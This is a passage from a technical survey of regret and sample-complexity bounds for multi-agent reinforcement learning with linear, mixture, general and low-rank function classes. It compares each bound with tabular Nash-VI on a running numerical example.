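$$P_h(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta_{j,h}\,\phi_j(s'\mid s,\mathbf a).$$

A linear mixture game can be thought of as a blend of $d$ known simulators in unknown proportions. *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games* (Chen, Zhou and Gu, 2021) introduced this model for games. Linear mixture games and linear Markov games are different classes, and neither contains the other.

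A tabular game can be written as either a linear game or a mixture game. The linear game has one feature for each pair of a state and a joint action, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, which takes $d=S\prod_iA_i$ features. In the mixture game, the weights have to be the transition probabilities, so there is one feature for each combination of state, joint action and next state, and $d=S^2\prod_iA_i$.

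| Features needed for the running example | 2 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|
| Linear game, $S\prod_iA_i$ | 250 | 31,250 |
| Linear mixture game, $S^2\prod_iA_i$ | 2,500 | 312,500 |

### Why a linear method pays for d three times

For a table with $d$ cells at each step, the Nash-VI proof starts from an error of about $H/\sqrt N$ in a cell visited $N$ times. Adding up these errors gives a regret with a single factor of $\sqrt d$.

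The algorithm of Xie and colleagues, OMNI-VI, plans backward with upper and lower values much as Nash-VI does, but it replaces the average in each cell with a least-squares regression on all past visits to that step. Its bonus is

$$\beta\,\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_{\tau}\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the feature vectors of past visits. The matrix $\Lambda$ records how much data the players have collected in each direction of the feature space. For a table it is diagonal, with entries $N+1$, and the bonus is just $\beta/\sqrt{N+1}$. For any features, the square roots add up to order $\sqrt{dK}$ over $K$ episodes, up to logarithms. So exploring $d$ directions costs the same as exploring $d$ cells.

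The extra cost is in $\beta$. In a table, $\beta$ can be $H$ up to logarithms. In a regression, the estimated coefficients $\widehat w$ have $d$ errors, and the usual proof controls all of them together by showing that the true coefficients $w$ lie in an ellipsoid:

$$(\widehat w-w)^\top\Lambda(\widehat w-w)\le\beta^2.$$

For a table with $d$ cells, the left side is the sum over cells of $N+1$ times the squared error. Each cell contributes about $H^2$, so the sum is about $dH^2$ and $\beta$ must be about $H\sqrt d$. The bonus then covers the worst point of the ellipsoid, where all the error is in the one cell under consideration. The bonus therefore allows for an error of $H\sqrt{d/N}$, when the actual error is about $H/\sqrt N$. This makes every bonus too large by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is 15.8 for 250 cells.

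A table avoids this by giving each cell its own confidence interval, which introduces a logarithm of the number of cells into the bound. For other features, one could likewise give each feature vector its own interval. But if there are $2^d$ feature vectors, the logarithm is of order $d$, so the bound does not improve.

The third factor of $\sqrt d$ has the same cause as the extra $\sqrt S$ in VI-ULCB: the next-step values depend on the data. Xie and colleagues therefore bound the error for all the value functions that their algorithm might produce. Such a function depends on $d$ regression coefficients and a $d\times d$ matrix, so the logarithm of the number of functions to cover is of order $d^2$. This raises $\beta$ from $H\sqrt d$ to $Hd$. Adding up the bonuses over $H$ steps gives a regret of order

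$$H\times Hd\times\sqrt{dK}=\sqrt{d^3H^4K},$$

which is their theorem, converted from $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$.

The covering argument has a further complication in games because equilibrium values in general-sum one-step games can jump when the payoffs barely change. A list of functions that covers all the payoffs therefore does not cover all the resulting values. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding the payoffs to a fixed grid before computing the CCE. The rounded game's CCE is still nearly a CCE of the original game, and only finitely many equilibria need to be considered. Chen, Zhou and Gu object that the grid takes memory exponential in $d$, but the algorithm never has to store it because it can round each coefficient when needed, in order $d^2$ time. Xie and colleagues leave open whether the rounding is necessary.

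### The zero-sum bound on a table

With $d=SAB$, the bound of Xie and colleagues becomes $\sqrt{H^4S^3A^3B^3K}$, which corresponds to a sample complexity of $H^4S^3A^3B^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Liu and colleagues compare this figure with $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ for their own algorithm, Nash-VI. For a gap of 1 in the running example, the first bound gives 156 billion episodes and the second gives 250,000, counting only the leading term for Nash-VI.

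We can find which changes remove the factor by making the linear method more like a tabular one, one change at a time. The table shows what multiplies $\sqrt K$ in the regret bound at each step.

| Method | Leading factor | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid, covering all linear value functions (OMNI-VI) | $\sqrt{d^3H^4}$ | 395,000 |
| Ellipsoid, covering lists of $S$ values (sketch) | $\sqrt{d^2H^4}$ | 25,000 |
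| One interval per cell, covering lists of $S$ values (VI-ULCB) | $\sqrt{dSH^4}$ | 5,000 |
| One interval per cell, no covering (Nash-VI, Hoeffding) | $\sqrt{dH^4}$ | 1,581 |
| The same with variances (Nash-VI, Bernstein) | $\sqrt{dH^3}$ | 500 |

The second row follows from the proof with one change, though it is not a published theorem. Xie and colleagues point out that a value function on a table is a list of $S$ numbers, so one can cover these lists directly. The logarithm of the number of lists needed is of order $S$. The ellipsoid already contributes $d$, which is at least $S$, so $\beta$ returns to about $H\sqrt d$. The largest single loss on a table, a factor of 15.8, thus comes from covering a far richer set of value functions than a table can have.

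### The best possible bound in terms of d

Some of the loss is unavoidable for any bound that depends only on $d$, $H$ and $K$. Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a single agent's regret in a linear mixture model can be as large as order $dH\sqrt T$, or

$$d\sqrt{H^3K}.$$

Chen, Zhou and Gu extend this to zero-sum games by adding a second player who has no influence. They also argue that the same bound holds for linear games.

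A variant of the earlier lower-bound problem shows where the $d$ comes from. The episode still breaks off with probability about $1/H$ at each step, but an action is now a list of $d$ signs, each plus or minus. Each sign has an unknown correct setting, and every wrong sign raises the probability of breaking off by $\delta$. This probability is linear in the signs, so about $d$ features are enough to describe it.

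As before, detecting a change of $\delta$ takes about $1/(H\delta^2)$ samples. If $\delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt{HK}$, then $K$ episodes are not enough, and the learner keeps getting a constant fraction of the $d$ signs wrong at every step. Each mistake costs about $\delta H$, so over $H$ steps and $K$ episodes the regret is of order

$$K\times H\times d\times\delta H=d\sqrt{H^3K}.$$

The probabilities are valid only if $d\delta$ is at most about $1/H$, which requires $K$ to be at least of order $d^2H$. The theorem of Chen, Zhou and Gu has the same condition. In a table the learner visits only one cell per step and can make only one mistake there, so the tabular bound has $\sqrt d$ where this one has $d$.

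For the running example with $d=250$, the lower bound for the class is about $7{,}900\sqrt K$. The factor of 790 then splits in two:

$$\underbrace{\sqrt d}_{15.8}\ \times\ \underbrace{\sqrt{Hd}}_{50}.$$

The first part is the difference between Nash-VI's bound and the best bound one could hope to prove for all linear games with 250 features. The second is the difference between that best bound and Xie and colleagues' bound.

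Even the first part doesn't establish how well an algorithm must do on a table. The hard problem has $2^{250}$ actions at each step, about $10^{75}$, while a table with 250 features has only 250 cells. The learner also receives the features in advance, so it could check whether they describe a table and, if so, run Nash-VI. It would then have the tabular guarantee on tables and the linear guarantee on other linear games.

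Some bandit algorithms adapt in a less artificial way. When the average rewards of $n$ actions are linear in $d$ features, these algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{dK\log n}$. This equals the linear rate of $d\sqrt K$ when there are $2^d$ actions, and the tabular rate of $\sqrt{dK}$, up to a logarithm, when each action has its own feature. A bound for linear games that also depended on the number of different feature vectors could recover the tabular rate in the same way.

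### How a single agent reaches the optimum

For one agent, the factor of $\sqrt{Hd}$ is gone, at least in very long runs. He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, prove a regret bound of order

$$d\sqrt{H^3K}+d^7H^8.$$

Their algorithm takes two ideas from tabular learning, both of which Nash-VI also uses.

One improvement uses variance estimates and again saves a factor of $\sqrt H$. A regression pools samples from different states and actions, and noisy samples can obscure the information in precise ones. He et al. therefore divide each squared error by an estimate of the sample's variance, which gives precise samples more weight.

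The other idea is to split the estimated value into the optimal value $V^\star$ and a small correction, so that only the correction needs a covering argument. This saves a factor of $\sqrt d$.

Combining the two creates a difficulty that does not arise with a table. The algorithm must choose a sample's weight when it collects the sample, because a weight chosen later could depend on the sample's own noise. But the regression reuses the sample in every later episode, each time with a new value function, so the weight must be right for value functions that the algorithm has not computed yet.

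He et al. solve this by keeping the upper values from rising and the lower values from falling. Each new upper estimate is the smaller of the newly computed value and the previous estimate. The correction can then only shrink, so a variance bound that holds in one episode also holds in later ones. But the minimum of many functions is more complicated than any one of them, and taking a new minimum in every episode would make the covering term grow with $K$. The algorithm therefore updates its values only when the determinant of $\Lambda$ has doubled at some step, which happens about $dH$ times, up to logarithmic factors.

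This construction is easy to get wrong. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu, Chen and Huang, 2022) claimed the same leading term slightly earlier, using a second, deliberately over-optimistic set of values to keep the estimates monotone. He and colleagues found an error in how these values were built. Hu and colleagues acknowledged the error in an erratum and credited the first valid proofs to He and colleagues and, separately, to Agarwal and colleagues.

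Also, the bound is optimal only when the number of episodes $K$ is very large. For a single agent with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, $d$ is 50 and the second term of the bound is about $8\times10^{19}$. The leading term exceeds it only after about $2\times10^{33}$ episodes.

### Why games resist variance weighting

In games, upper values can go up again when the equilibrium changes, even if every change in the payoff estimates is downward.

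A variant of the earlier game with cooperators and defectors shows how. The game is symmetric, and the entries are the upper estimates for the player who chooses the row.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.02 |

Defecting is better by 0.01 whatever the other player does, so both players defect and each gets 0.02. New data then lower both payoff estimates for defecting by 0.02, to 0.98 and 0. Now cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so both players cooperate and each gets 0.99. No payoff estimate has gone up, but the upper value has risen from 0.02 to 0.99.

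The algorithm can't keep the old value of 0.02, because that number was an upper bound on what a player could earn against an opponent who defects. The opponent now cooperates, and the best response may be worth 0.99. Zero-sum games have the same problem, because the one-step games that combine upper and lower estimates are general-sum.

*Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (Zheng and Lin, 2025) names this as the main obstacle to using variance weights with several agents. As of November 2025, it still listed $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ as the best bound for two-player zero-sum linear games, so it is unknown whether any algorithm reaches $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ in these games. For a class with 250 features, the best possible factor is between 7,900 and 395,000.

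The covering cost looks easier to remove than the $\sqrt H$. Zheng and Lin study the linear version of robust games, where $\sigma_i$ is the distance from the true probabilities that player $i$ allows for. They bound the CCE regret by

$$dH\,\min\Big\{H,\frac1{\min_i\sigma_i}\Big\}\sqrt K,$$

leaving out a factor for the number of players. Their bonus uses only the $d$ diagonal entries of $\Lambda^{-1}$ instead of the whole matrix, so there are far fewer value functions to cover, and $\beta$ grows as $\sqrt d$. When the distances are close to zero, the bound is $dH^2\sqrt K$. On the two-player table that is $25{,}000\sqrt K$, the same as the sketch in the second row above.

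A linear model requires conditions on the features and transitions. Zheng and Lin say that a table's features satisfy the feature conditions. With other features, the bonuses may never shrink enough. Zheng and Lin give an example with three states and two actions in which the sum of the bonuses grows linearly in $K$.

### Mixture games have matching bounds

For zero-sum mixture games, Chen, Zhou and Gu do reach the optimum. Converted to episodes, the regret of their algorithm, Nash-UCRL, is at most of order

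$$\sqrt{(d^2H^3+dH^4)K}+d^2H^3+d^3H^2.$$

If $d$ is at least $H$ and $K$ is large, this is $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithms.

Nash-UCRL uses variance weights without needing monotone values, because its regression is set up differently. For any value function $V$, the expected value of the next state is

$$P_hV(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{j=1}^d\theta_{j,h}\Big(\sum_{s'}\phi_j(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)V(s')\Big).$$

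The numbers in large brackets are known, and the weights $\theta_{j,h}$ are the same for every $V$. The algorithm can therefore label each sample with its current value function and never relabel it. That function was fixed before the environment drew the next state, so the proof needs no covering argument, and the variance estimate has to be right only for that function. In a linear game, however, the unknown coefficients depend on $V$, so the algorithm must relabel all its old samples whenever $V$ changes.

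The drawback for tables is that $d$ is $S$ times larger. With $d=2{,}500$, the leading term is about $79{,}000\sqrt K$, 158 times that of Nash-VI. It is still only a fifth of the bound of Xie and colleagues on the same table, even though the model has ten times as many features. The additional terms come to about 1.6 trillion, so the leading term exceeds them only after $4\times10^{14}$ episodes.

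Chen, Zhou and Gu remark that techniques specific to tables would improve their result. For example, the 2,500 weights fall into 250 blocks, one for each state and joint action, and a sample from one block carries no information about the others. An algorithm could therefore use a separate confidence ellipsoid for each block, with $S=10$ dimensions instead of 2,500. This should give the same leading term as the earlier variance-based sketch for general-sum tables, $\sqrt{H^3S^2AB\,K}$, or $1{,}581\sqrt K$. This argument is also a sketch, but it suggests that most of the factor of 158 comes from using one confidence set for all the weights.

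### General-sum games

For general-sum linear games with any number of players, Zheng and Lin give the best known regret bound as $\sqrt{d^3H^5K}$ and attribute it to Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo (2023). This bound has one more factor of $\sqrt H$ than the zero-sum bound. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) points out that the algorithm also has to solve for a Nash equilibrium of every one-step game, which brings back the intractability and instability described earlier.

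The most favourable-looking bound is for mixture games. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize without Bonus*, propose an algorithm called VMG that explores without any bonuses. Each iteration has three parts:

1. The algorithm computes an equilibrium $\pi$ of its current model, which can be a CCE.
2. It fits a new model to the data, but favours models in which the players could earn a lot by deviating from $\pi$.
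3. It plays one episode with $\pi$ and one further episode for each player, in which that player switches to its best response under the new model.

If a favoured model misestimates how much a player could gain, the extra episodes will reveal the error. Yang and colleagues bound the regret by $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $K$ is the number of iterations.

The table gives the factor multiplying $\sqrt K$ for each bound on the running example.

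| | Leading factor | 2 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear games, $d=S\prod_iA_i$ | $\sqrt{d^3H^5}$ | 1.25 million | 1.7 billion |
| VMG, $d=S^2\prod_iA_i$ | $\sqrt{d^2H^3}$ | 79,000 | 9.9 million |
| Multi-Nash-VI | $\sqrt{H^4S^2\prod_iA_i}$ | 5,000 | 55,900 |

VMG's regret bound has a lower power of $H$ than Multi-Nash-VI's, but this rarely helps in a tabular game. Since $d=S^2\prod_iA_i$ there, VMG's bound is smaller only if $H>d$. In the two-player example, an episode would have to last more than 2,500 steps.

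The two bounds also apply to different kinds of regret. The VMG regret averages the players' gaps, while equilibrium regret as defined here takes the largest, which can be up to $m$ times the average. More seriously, the VMG regret counts only the episodes played with $\pi$, which are one in three when there are two players. The other episodes may have a large gap even when the model is perfect. In matching pennies, for example, always playing heads is a best response to an opponent who mixes evenly, but the opponent could then gain ½ by deviating. If the regret included such episodes, it could grow linearly.

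VMG's result is therefore best read as a sample-complexity bound, which Yang and colleagues state as $md^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for an average gap of $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=1$ in the two-player example, the bound is 12.5 billion episodes, compared with 25 million for Multi-Nash-VI.

The figures in the table do not follow directly from the theorem, which requires each of the $d$ features to be a complete set of transition probabilities and the feature vector for any given transition to have length at most 1. Together these conditions imply $d\le S^2$, which is 100 in the running example and too few for a tabular model. The figures are probably still right, because such length limits usually affect only the logarithms in a bound.

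A regret bound that counts every episode may be possible for general-sum mixture games. Nothing in the regression of Chen, Zhou and Gu seems to rely on zero-sum rewards. Their confidence sets contain the true weights whatever the players' rewards are, and they do not use the equilibrium value $V^\star$, whose absence caused difficulties in the tabular general-sum case. An algorithm could keep a pair of estimates for each player, as Multi-Nash-VI does, and solve for a CCE at each state. Summing the bonuses over the players should then bound the regret by order $m\,d\sqrt{H^3K}$ for large $K$. Even if this sketch is correct, the bound would not improve on Multi-Nash-VI for the running example.

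### When the linear bound is the smaller one

Linear models are meant for games in which $d$ is much smaller than the number of cells. How much smaller it has to be depends on the bound. In a zero-sum game, the bound of Xie and colleagues beats the leading term of Nash-VI if

$$d^3<\frac{SAB}{H}.$$

In the running example, this condition allows at most 2 features. If an algorithm reached $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, the condition would be $d^2<SAB$, which would allow up to 15. With a million states and everything else unchanged, the limit rises to 135 features under the current condition and would rise to 5,000 under the hypothetical one.

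For a general-sum game with five players, we compare the linear bound with the weaker bound of Multi-Nash-VI. The linear bound is smaller when $d^3<S^2\prod_iA_i/H$, which here allows up to 31 features, even though the table has 31,250 cells at each step.

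## What do bounds for general function classes give on a table?

A linear model works only if the learner knows the right features in advance. Theory for general function classes drops this requirement. The learner starts with a set of candidate value functions or transition models, such as everything a given neural network can represent, and the main assumption is that the set contains the true one. Many of the resulting regret bounds have the form

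$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\ \lesssim\ H^{c}\sqrt{D\,\log N\,K}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidates or, for an infinite class, the number needed to approximate every candidate closely. The complexity $D$ measures how often predictions that fit all the earlier data can be wrong on new data.

For a table, $D$ and $\log N$ are both at least on the order of the number of cells, $S\prod_iA_i$. This number therefore appears squared under the root, rather than to the first power as in the bound for a tabular algorithm.

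### Measuring surprise

Suppose two candidate functions agree on every state and joint action seen so far but disagree on the next one, so at least one of them is wrong there. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence in which this can happen at every step. In a table, the values in other cells don't determine a cell's value, so each cell can appear once in the sequence and the eluder dimension is $S\prod_iA_i$. For linear functions of $d$ features it is about $d$, because data in $d$ independent directions determine the whole function.

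Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent RL*, define a related measure for games, the multi-agent decoupling coefficient. A candidate $f$ predicts a value $V_f^\pi$ for each joint policy $\pi$. Its error on the data from an earlier policy $\pi^j$ is

$$\ell^j(f,\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^j}\Big[\big(f_h-r_h-P_hV^{\pi}_{f,h+1}\big)^2\Big],$$

the mean squared difference between what $f$ predicts at step $h$ and the reward plus what it predicts from the next step onward. The coefficient is the smallest $D\ge1$ such that, for every player, every $\mu>0$ and every sequence of candidates $f^k$ and policies $\pi^k$,

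$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_{f^k}^{\pi^k}-V^{\pi^k}\big)\ \le\ \frac1\mu\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j<k}\ell^j(f^k,\pi^k)+\mu D+6DH.$$

The left side of the inequality is the total amount by which the candidates overestimate the policies' values. Apart from an allowance that depends on $D$, this total can be large only if the candidates fit the earlier data badly.

In single-agent versions, the inequality has to hold only when $\pi^k$ is the optimal policy under $f^k$. General-sum games have no such link between values and equilibrium policies, so the inequality must hold for arbitrary policies. Xiong and colleagues prove that $D$ is at most of order $H$ times the eluder dimension, up to logarithmic factors, which gives $HS\prod_iA_i$ for a table.

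### Regression plus an equilibrium oracle

Their algorithm, MAMEX (Multi-Agent Maximize-to-EXplore), has no bonuses. In each episode it does the following:

1. For each player $i$ and each deterministic joint policy $\pi$, it computes
$$\overline V_i(\pi)=\max_f\big\{V_f^\pi-\eta\,L(f,\pi)\big\},$$
where $L$ is the regression loss of $f$ on all past data. The first term favours candidates under which $\pi$ looks good, and the second favours candidates that fit.
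2. It treats whole policies as the actions of a one-shot game with payoffs $\overline V_i$, and asks an oracle for an NE, CE or CCE of that game.
3. It draws a joint policy from the equilibrium and plays one episode with it.

The oracle has a lot to do. In the running example each player has $5^{100}$, or about $10^{70}$, deterministic policies.

The regret proof is short. The true value function is one of the candidates, and with high probability its loss is at most some $E$, so $\overline V_i$ underrates no policy by more than $\eta E$. A player's gain from deviating is then at most $\eta E$ plus the amount by which the chosen candidate overrates the current policy, minus $\eta$ times that candidate's loss. Setting $1/\mu=\eta/4$ in the definition of $D$ makes the losses cancel, up to another $\eta E$ per episode. For each player this leaves a total of order

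$$\eta EK+\frac{D}{\eta}+DH.$$

In the value-based version, $E$ is of order $H^3(\log N+\log|\Pi|)$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of deterministic joint policies. The policies enter because the loss has to be reliable for all of them at once. Xiong and colleagues set $\eta=4/\sqrt K$, which adds the two costs instead of multiplying them under a root. Their calculation for linear games, applied to a table with $d=S\prod_iA_i$, gives

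$$H^3\Big(S\prod_iA_i+\log|\Pi|\Big)\sqrt K.$$

With two players this is $572{,}000\sqrt K$, of which the policies account for slightly more than half. With five players it is 32 million times $\sqrt K$. (Their regret adds up the players' gaps, which contributes a further factor of $m$ that these figures leave out.)

Much of this is easy to recover. The regression loss at one step involves only the policy at the next step, so it should be enough to count policies one step at a time, and their logarithm is then smaller than the table. Dividing $\eta$ by $H$ balances the two costs, and the bound becomes

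$$\sqrt{H^3S\prod_iA_i\ \times\ HS\prod_iA_i\ \times K}\;=\;H^2S\Big(\prod_iA_i\Big)\sqrt K,$$

or $25{,}000\sqrt K$ with two players. This is only a sketch, but it arrives at the same figure as the earlier sketch for linear methods, and for the same reason: the proof allows for all the regression error to sit in one cell. Multi-Nash-VI has $5{,}000\sqrt K$. The remaining ratio is $\sqrt{\prod_iA_i}$, which is 5 with two players and 56 with five.

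The guarantee also covers only deviations to policies without memory. MAMEX draws one deterministic joint policy for the whole episode, so a player who remembers earlier moves could guess which one the others are following, and the regret doesn't count deviations that use this memory.

### When the learner has to find the features

In a low-rank game the transition probabilities have the linear form $\langle\phi(s,\mathbf a),w(s')\rangle$ with $d$ features, but the learner knows neither $\phi$ nor $w$, only a class $\mathcal M$ that contains them. Ni, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games*, fit both by maximum likelihood, build a bonus from the fitted features, and compute an equilibrium of the resulting optimistic game. Their algorithm finds an ε-approximate NE, CE or CCE within order

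$$\frac{H^6d^4\big(\prod_iA_i\big)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log^2|\mathcal M|$$

iterations, leaving out other logarithms. This is a sample-complexity bound with no regret guarantee, because the players deliberately act at random while they explore.

The square of $\prod_iA_i$ comes from the random actions. The fitted features change in every iteration, so a bonus computed from them is reliable only if the data cover all joint actions. The players therefore follow the current policy up to some step and then choose uniformly among the joint actions. The mean squared error may be $\prod_iA_i$ times larger for a policy that always picks one joint action than in these data. The proof makes this comparison twice, once to show that the bonuses are large enough and once to show that they shrink. Each comparison multiplies the bound on the gap by $\sqrt{\prod_iA_i}$, so together they multiply it by $\prod_iA_i$.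 Converting the gap to a number of iterations squares this factor.

The gap also contains a factor of $d^2$. One $d$ enters through the size of the bonus, because of the regularisation that keeps the feature matrix invertible. The other is the product of a $\sqrt d$ from exploring the directions of the true features and a $\sqrt d$ from exploring those of the fitted features.

One of the three powers of $H$ in the gap comes from the range of the values, and another comes from adding errors over $H$ steps. The third seems to come from the optimistic values, which can grow to about $H^2$ because the algorithm adds a bonus of up to $H$ at every step without capping the total.

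Each iteration takes about $H$ episodes to collect data for all the steps, because once the players have acted at random, the rest of the trajectory no longer shows which states the policy would reach. This raises the power of $H$ to seven.

A table has rank at most $S$, because the features can be the transition probabilities themselves. That makes $d$ only 10 in the running example, but it moves the difficulty into the class. $\mathcal M$ then has to contain every possible transition table, and $\log|\mathcal M|$ is about $S^2\prod_iA_i$, the number of entries. The number of episodes becomes

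$$\frac{H^7S^8\big(\prod_iA_i\big)^4}{\varepsilon^2},$$

or $4\times10^{20}$ for a gap of 1 with two players. A bound that hides $\log^2|\mathcal M|$ among the logarithms would look about six million times smaller.

Ni and colleagues avoid exponential growth in the number of players when the game has a factorised structure. Each player has a local state, and its next local state depends only on its own action and on the current local states of at most $L$ players. The algorithm then fits a separate small model for each player, and the bound becomes

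$$\frac{m^4H^6\,d^{\,2(L+1)^2}\big(\max_iA_i\big)^{2(L+1)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

iterations, where $d$ is now the rank of each local model. Players can still affect everyone eventually, through chains of neighbours. With fifty players, five actions each, $L=2$ and $d=10$, the factors other than $H$ and $\varepsilon$ come to about $10^{29}$. That is enormous, but in the general bound the factor for joint actions alone would be $5^{100}$, or about $10^{70}$. Some exponential dependence on $L$ is unavoidable, as Ni and colleagues note from a lower bound for single-agent problems.

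### Errors that compound over the episode

*Efficient Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Optimistic Equilibrium Computation* (Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause, 2022) studies games with continuous states, in which the next state is an unknown function of the current state and actions, plus noise. Its algorithm, H-MARL, fits this function with a statistical model that includes error bars. For every joint policy and every player, H-MARL computes the highest reward the player could get under any transitions within the error bars. It then plays a CCE of the game that has these "hallucinated" values as payoffs.

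After $K$ episodes each player's regret is at most

$$\bar L\,H^{3/2}\sqrt{K\,\mathcal I_K},$$

where $\mathcal I_K$ is the largest total predictive variance that the model could have along $K$ episodes of data. This is the counterpart of $D$, and for smooth functions it often grows only logarithmically. The trouble is in $\bar L$, which contains the factor

$$\Big(1+(L_f+2\beta L_\sigma)\sqrt{1+mL_\pi}\Big)^{H-1}.$$

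The constants $L_f$, $L_\sigma$ and $L_\pi$ limit how quickly the transition function, the model's uncertainty and the policies change between nearby states, and $\beta$ is the width of the error bars.

The proof compares the true trajectory with the hallucinated one under the same noise. After one step they differ by at most the width of the error bars. From then on, the two trajectories start each step from different states, and the players may act differently in them, so the distance between the trajectories can grow by a constant factor at every step. Even with $L_f=L_\pi=1$ and $L_\sigma=0$, ten steps of this growth multiply an early error by about 8,500 with two players and 69,000 with five.

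Tabular bounds have no exponential factor because they do not depend on the distance between states. If a model predicts the wrong next state with probability $p$, the expected loss is at most $pH$, whatever states follow. Errors at different steps therefore add instead of multiplying. The same argument would work for H-MARL if the noise were Gaussian with known variance, since a small error in the predicted mean would then change the distribution of the next state only slightly. So the exponential factor seems to come from the proof, at least for such noise.

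H-MARL has no tabular version to compare because it assumes that noise has the same distribution everywhere. In a tabular game, the randomness usually varies with the state and the players' actions.

### Hidden states

Players in a partially observed game see only their own observations, which may reveal little about the state. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* proves that NE, CE and CCE regret can still be bounded by $\sqrt K$ times an unspecified polynomial in $S$, $H$, $1/\alpha$ and the numbers of joint actions and joint observations.

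$\alpha$ measures how well the joint observations distinguish the states. Formally, it is a lower bound on the $S$-th singular value of the matrix of observation probabilities. If there are two states and the players see a signal that matches the true state 55% of the time, $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the signal matched only 50% of the time, $\alpha$ would be zero and the theorem would not apply.

The algorithm keeps every model whose likelihood on the past observations is close to the best. It assigns each joint policy the highest value that any remaining model allows, and plays an equilibrium of these optimistic values. The permitted shortfall in log-likelihood is of order

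$$H\Big(S^2\prod_iA_i+S\,O\Big),$$

where $O$ is the number of joint observations. This is a count of unknown probabilities, and only the second part, for the observations, is due to partial observation. In a fully observed version of the two-player example, with $O=S$, the first part is 25,000 and the second is 1,000.

The dependence on $1/\alpha$ also comes from partial observation and is unavoidable even for a single player. The learner has to infer the hidden transitions from the probabilities of observation sequences, which magnifies errors when the observations are nearly uninformative. If one observation is not enough and the players need $n$ in a row to tell the states apart, the bound contains the $n$-th power of the number of joint actions, which the paper notes is also unavoidable in general. In that case the theorem is no longer a true regret bound, because it bounds only the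 gaps of the policies the algorithm computes, and the players also take random actions while exploring.

When every player sees the state, $\alpha$ equals 1 and the algorithm reduces to a likelihood method for estimating a transition table. The theorem doesn't state the exponents of $H$, $S$ and $\prod_iA_i$, but we can infer likely exponents from the decoupling argument. On a table, a likelihood method has $D$ of order $H^3S\prod_iA_i$ and $\log N$ of order $HS^2\prod_iA_i$, so balancing the two terms would give a regret of $H^2S^{3/2}(\prod_iA_i)\sqrt K$. In the running example this is $79{,}000\sqrt K$, the same as for VMG in the previous section.

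### How much should the gap count against these results?

The table converts each bound into episodes for a gap of 1, omitting constants, ordinary logarithms and separate factors of $m$.

| | Episodes | 2 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Nash-VI | $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 25 million | 3.1 billion |
| MAMEX, rebalanced (sketch) | $H^4S^2(\prod_iA_i)^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 625 million | 9.8 trillion |
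| Likelihood method (sketch) | $H^4S^3(\prod_iA_i)^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 6.3 billion | 98 trillion |
| MAMEX, as published | $H^6(S\prod_iA_i+\log\lvert\Pi\rvert)^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 330 billion | $10^{15}$ |
| Ni and colleagues | $H^7S^8(\prod_iA_i)^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $4\times10^{20}$ | $10^{29}$ |

Nobody would use these methods on a table, because they were designed for other purposes. Xiong and colleagues were looking for the weakest assumption under which one framework could learn all three equilibria. The work on partially observed games was meant to establish whether a rich class of them could be learned from a polynomial number of episodes, given that the worst cases need exponentially many. An extra power of $S$ hardly matters for either purpose.

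The bounds are also poor predictors of the algorithms' performance. Ni and colleagues tested a neural-network version of their method on randomly generated zero-sum games with three hidden states, three actions per player and ten steps. In the hardest of three environments, an opponent trained to exploit the final policy gained 0.08 on average, compared with 0.27 against a standard deep-learning baseline. Under the matching theorem, guaranteeing a gap of 1 would take nearly $10^{15}$ iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors.

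Sessa and colleagues tested H-MARL on a simulated lane merge with two automated cars, one human-driven car and 150 steps per episode. After about 30 episodes, the automated cars did about as well as if the algorithm had known the human driver's behaviour from the start. With the constants used above, the exponential factor for 150 steps would be about $10^{65}$. They used a sampling approximation instead of the exact optimistic values, so the experiment does not test the theorem directly, but it showed no sign of errors growing at anything near that rate.

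Better proofs cannot bring a bound that depends only on the eluder dimension, $\log N$, $H$ and $K$ down to the tabular rate. A linear game with $d$ features and a table with $d$ cells both have an eluder dimension and a $\log N$ of about $d$. Yet the lower bound for linear games is $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, while a single agent can achieve $\sqrt{dH^3K}$ on the table. A bound in these four quantities has to cover the linear game, so it must grow as $d$ on the table too, instead of $\sqrt{d}$. To recover the tabular rate, a general theory needs another quantity that distinguishes the two classes, such as whether an error in one cell can affect predictions in the others.

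## What does it cost to give each player its own features?

The linear and general function classes so far represent the values of joint actions, so in the tabular case their complexity grows with the product of the players' action counts.

The alternative is to do with features what V-learning does with a table, and have each player model only how well its own actions do on average. Player $i$ has a known vector $\phi_i(s,a_i)$ of $d$ features for each state and each of its own actions. The model assumes that for any function $V$ of the next state,

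$$\mathbb E_{\mathbf a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i,h}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a)+P_hV(s,\mathbf a)\big]=\langle\phi_i(s,a_i),\theta\rangle .$$

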